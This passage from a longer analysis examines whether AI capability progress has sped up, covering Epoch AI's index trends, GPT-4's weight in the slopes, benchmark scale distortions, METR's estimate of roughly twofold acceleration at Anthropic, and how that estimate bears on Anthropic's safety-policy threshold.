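Suppose we initially think there is a one-in-five chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Out of 100 such cases, 20 have a real acceleration, and we can generously assume that the detector catches all of them. It also raises a false alarm in 38% of the other 80, or about 30. An alarm is therefore right only about 40% of the time. That is twice the initial chance, so an alarm is worth investigating, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but it falls far short of proving that progress has accelerated.

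The simulated data were also unusually clean, since every model had a single capability and no tester changed the software or the computing budget halfway through. The 38% therefore excludes false alarms caused by a changing mix of skills or by bad links between old and new benchmarks.

On the real data, the method's estimate of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2, so it did not formally detect an acceleration. But the 2024 bend no longer depends on a few months of data, because the best models have kept up the faster pace in more than two years of later scores. The evidence is weaker for the slow period before the bend.

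### How much depends on GPT-4

We can test this with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. Its line for non-reasoning models runs through ten record-setters, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the next model on the line, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Nine of the ten models came out in the second year, so GPT-4 very strongly influences the slope.

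The table shows how the speed-up changes if the early scores change while the reasoning models still gain 14.2 points a year. "Stretching" multiplies each score's distance below 130 by the same factor and leaves scores above 130 unchanged.

| Change to the early scores | Non-reasoning trend, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 at the top of its 90% interval (130.1) | 4.7 | 3.0 |
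| GPT-4 at the bottom of its interval (120.8) | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Everything below 130 stretched 2.4 times, which also puts GPT-4 at 120.8 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 left out | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Everything below 130 stretched 4.3 times | 14.2 | 1.0 |

To remove all of the acceleration, we would have to stretch the scale below 130 by a factor of 4.3. That would put GPT-4 at about 114, roughly 7 points below the bottom of its interval. So measurement error in GPT-4's score alone is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though it could easily explain a good part of it. This conclusion had weaker support in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, where GPT-4's interval went down to 114.6.

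However, the interval assumes that the logistic curve is right and that benchmarks have no ceiling below 100%. Faulty questions can lower the ceiling, which could shrink the estimated distances between early models that were already close to the top of the older tests. In the earlier example of wrong answer keys, an improvement of 24 points looked like one of 6.5, or 3.7 times smaller. But that example involved a single, nearly saturated benchmark. To shrink the whole lower part of the scale this much, most of the tests those models took would need a problem about as bad. A factor of 4.3 therefore seems implausible, though a factor of 1.5 or 2 does not.

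Leaving out GPT-4 reduces the estimated acceleration from 2.2 to 1.3 times. From Claude 3 Opus on, non-reasoning models improved by almost 11 points a year, three quarters of the later rate. Other developers were improving about as fast in 2023. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus the following February, which is also 11 points a year. The slow period may therefore reflect GPT-4's large lead, and the year others took to catch up, more than the pace of the field as a whole. GPT-4 was the frontier, so we can't just drop it, but the estimate is imprecise because it depends so heavily on one model.

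A smooth change of scale, with no sharp corner at 130, can also remove the acceleration. If each ECI point counts for slightly less than the one before, so that a point's value halves every 16 points, the two lines have the same slope. As with the exponential version of capability, no predicted score changes.

But bending the scale to remove the acceleration of 2024 introduces a marked slowdown after August 2025. On the ordinary scale, the best reasoning models improved by just under 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. On the bent scale, growth is 43% slower in the second period than in the first. The bent scale would also lose the steady relationship with METR's time horizon, which has kept doubling about every five ECI points. Neither problem proves that the ordinary scale is right, but a smooth bend doesn't make progress steady over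 the whole period.

### A one-off gain, or a flaw the measures share

A one-time improvement can look like faster growth for a while. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and a new technique adds 5 points once, that year's gain is 15 points. Someone who fits a bent line soon afterwards will see an acceleration, even though growth has already returned to 10 points a year.

Epoch AI's separate lines allow for such a jump. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, or about four months of progress at the later rate. But the lines also differ in slope, and the steeper one has continued for 21 months, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, so a single jump can't explain the data. A temporary speedup lasting several years is harder to rule out. Developers started with little reinforcement learning and have been able to increase it quickly, which may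 produce several years of fast growth that ends once reinforcement learning takes up most of their computing power. A trend line fitted during those years would look the same whether the speedup was temporary or permanent.

Several measures may also share a flaw, which would be a bigger problem. Once models become good at mathematics and code with checkable answers, benchmark makers publish harder tests of the same kind, and developers train for them. The index then contains more and more tests of the skills that are improving fastest. As in the example of two steady skills, its curve can bend upwards even though no skill has sped up. Any two indices built from such tests could bend at the same time, so their agreement would not confirm that progress had accelerated.

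METR's time horizon is a partial answer. It bases task difficulty on how long humans take, and every model in a comparison attempts the same tasks, so adding new benchmarks can't change the slope of its trend. Its growth also sped up, although estimates of how much vary. Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues cite METR's own finding that the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for more recent models, which would be twice as fast as the original trend.

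The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale probably makes this acceleration look too small. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability adds a lot to the horizon. The best models crossed most of this stretch just before the speed-up, going from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 30 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The horizon probably grew faster than ability in those months. Correcting for this would lower the early growth rate and so increase the acceleration.

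Still, *METR Time Horizons* warns that the faster growth could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, since developers concentrate on coding. The time horizon makes it less likely that a changing mix of benchmarks caused the bend, but it can't show that AI progress has sped up on tasks that developers train for less.

### The scores since June 2026

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the line to the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November gives a predicted score of 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The model scored 174, which is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but add that it is "just one data point".

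From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose by 11.5 points in five months, or roughly 27 points a year. But Epoch AI changed its method between the two scores. If the change added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra, the rate is about 20 points a year. That would still be faster than 14 points a year, but five months is a short period. A series that ends with a record-setting model also always makes recent progress look fast, and the detector's false alarms come from this kind of situation.

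### Anthropic's internal index

Stronger evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. The company's own version of the index, the AECI, includes unreleased models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

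According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in that earlier period was already faster than it had been before the first bend.

| Analysis of the AECI | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
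| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row casts the most doubt on the main estimate. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In the first case, part of the 1.9 would be an artefact of the low baseline. The low end of the second row is also close to no acceleration.

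Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this on the index and other evidence, including the redacted material. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

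As in 2024, critics ask whether the bend is really a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), concedes that the public models alone would fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in speed afterwards. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.)

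dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found a middle position. A jump with Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by less than 2 points, and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. If that is right, the internal data contain fewer independent points than the chart suggests. The evidence for some change of slope seems reasonably good, but a jump and a change of slope are hard to separate with about a year of data from one company.

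Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate as of October 2026, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in November Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The two companies use different indices and different models, and without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether one accelerated while the other didn't or whether their scales differ.

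### When a safety rule depends on a slope

These slopes now matter for decisions about risk because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

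Applying a rule like this requires an estimate, and Anthropic's was very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described AI's effect as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

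METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, interprets it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

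The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone can't show whether growth is above or below 2. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, which affects any ratio of two slopes. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, so Anthropic and Epoch AI could use different anchors and get the same answer.

The trend line in METR's chart now rises by 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If it rose by about 15 a year before October 2025, the index gained roughly 24 points in the earlier period and 29 in the last year. On a scale where the value of a point halves every 29 points, growth would have been the same in both periods. This rescaling is milder than the one needed to remove the acceleration of 2024. A company could therefore be well past its threshold on one scale and far from it on another that predicts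 the same benchmark scores. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because the company can also act on its expectations and on other evidence.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimate to mean that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This follows if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. The same arithmetic gives 1.3 if we start from the 1.4 for all developers. They calculate that the 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. They now all expect a system in 2027 that a company would rather rely on than its entire human research staff.
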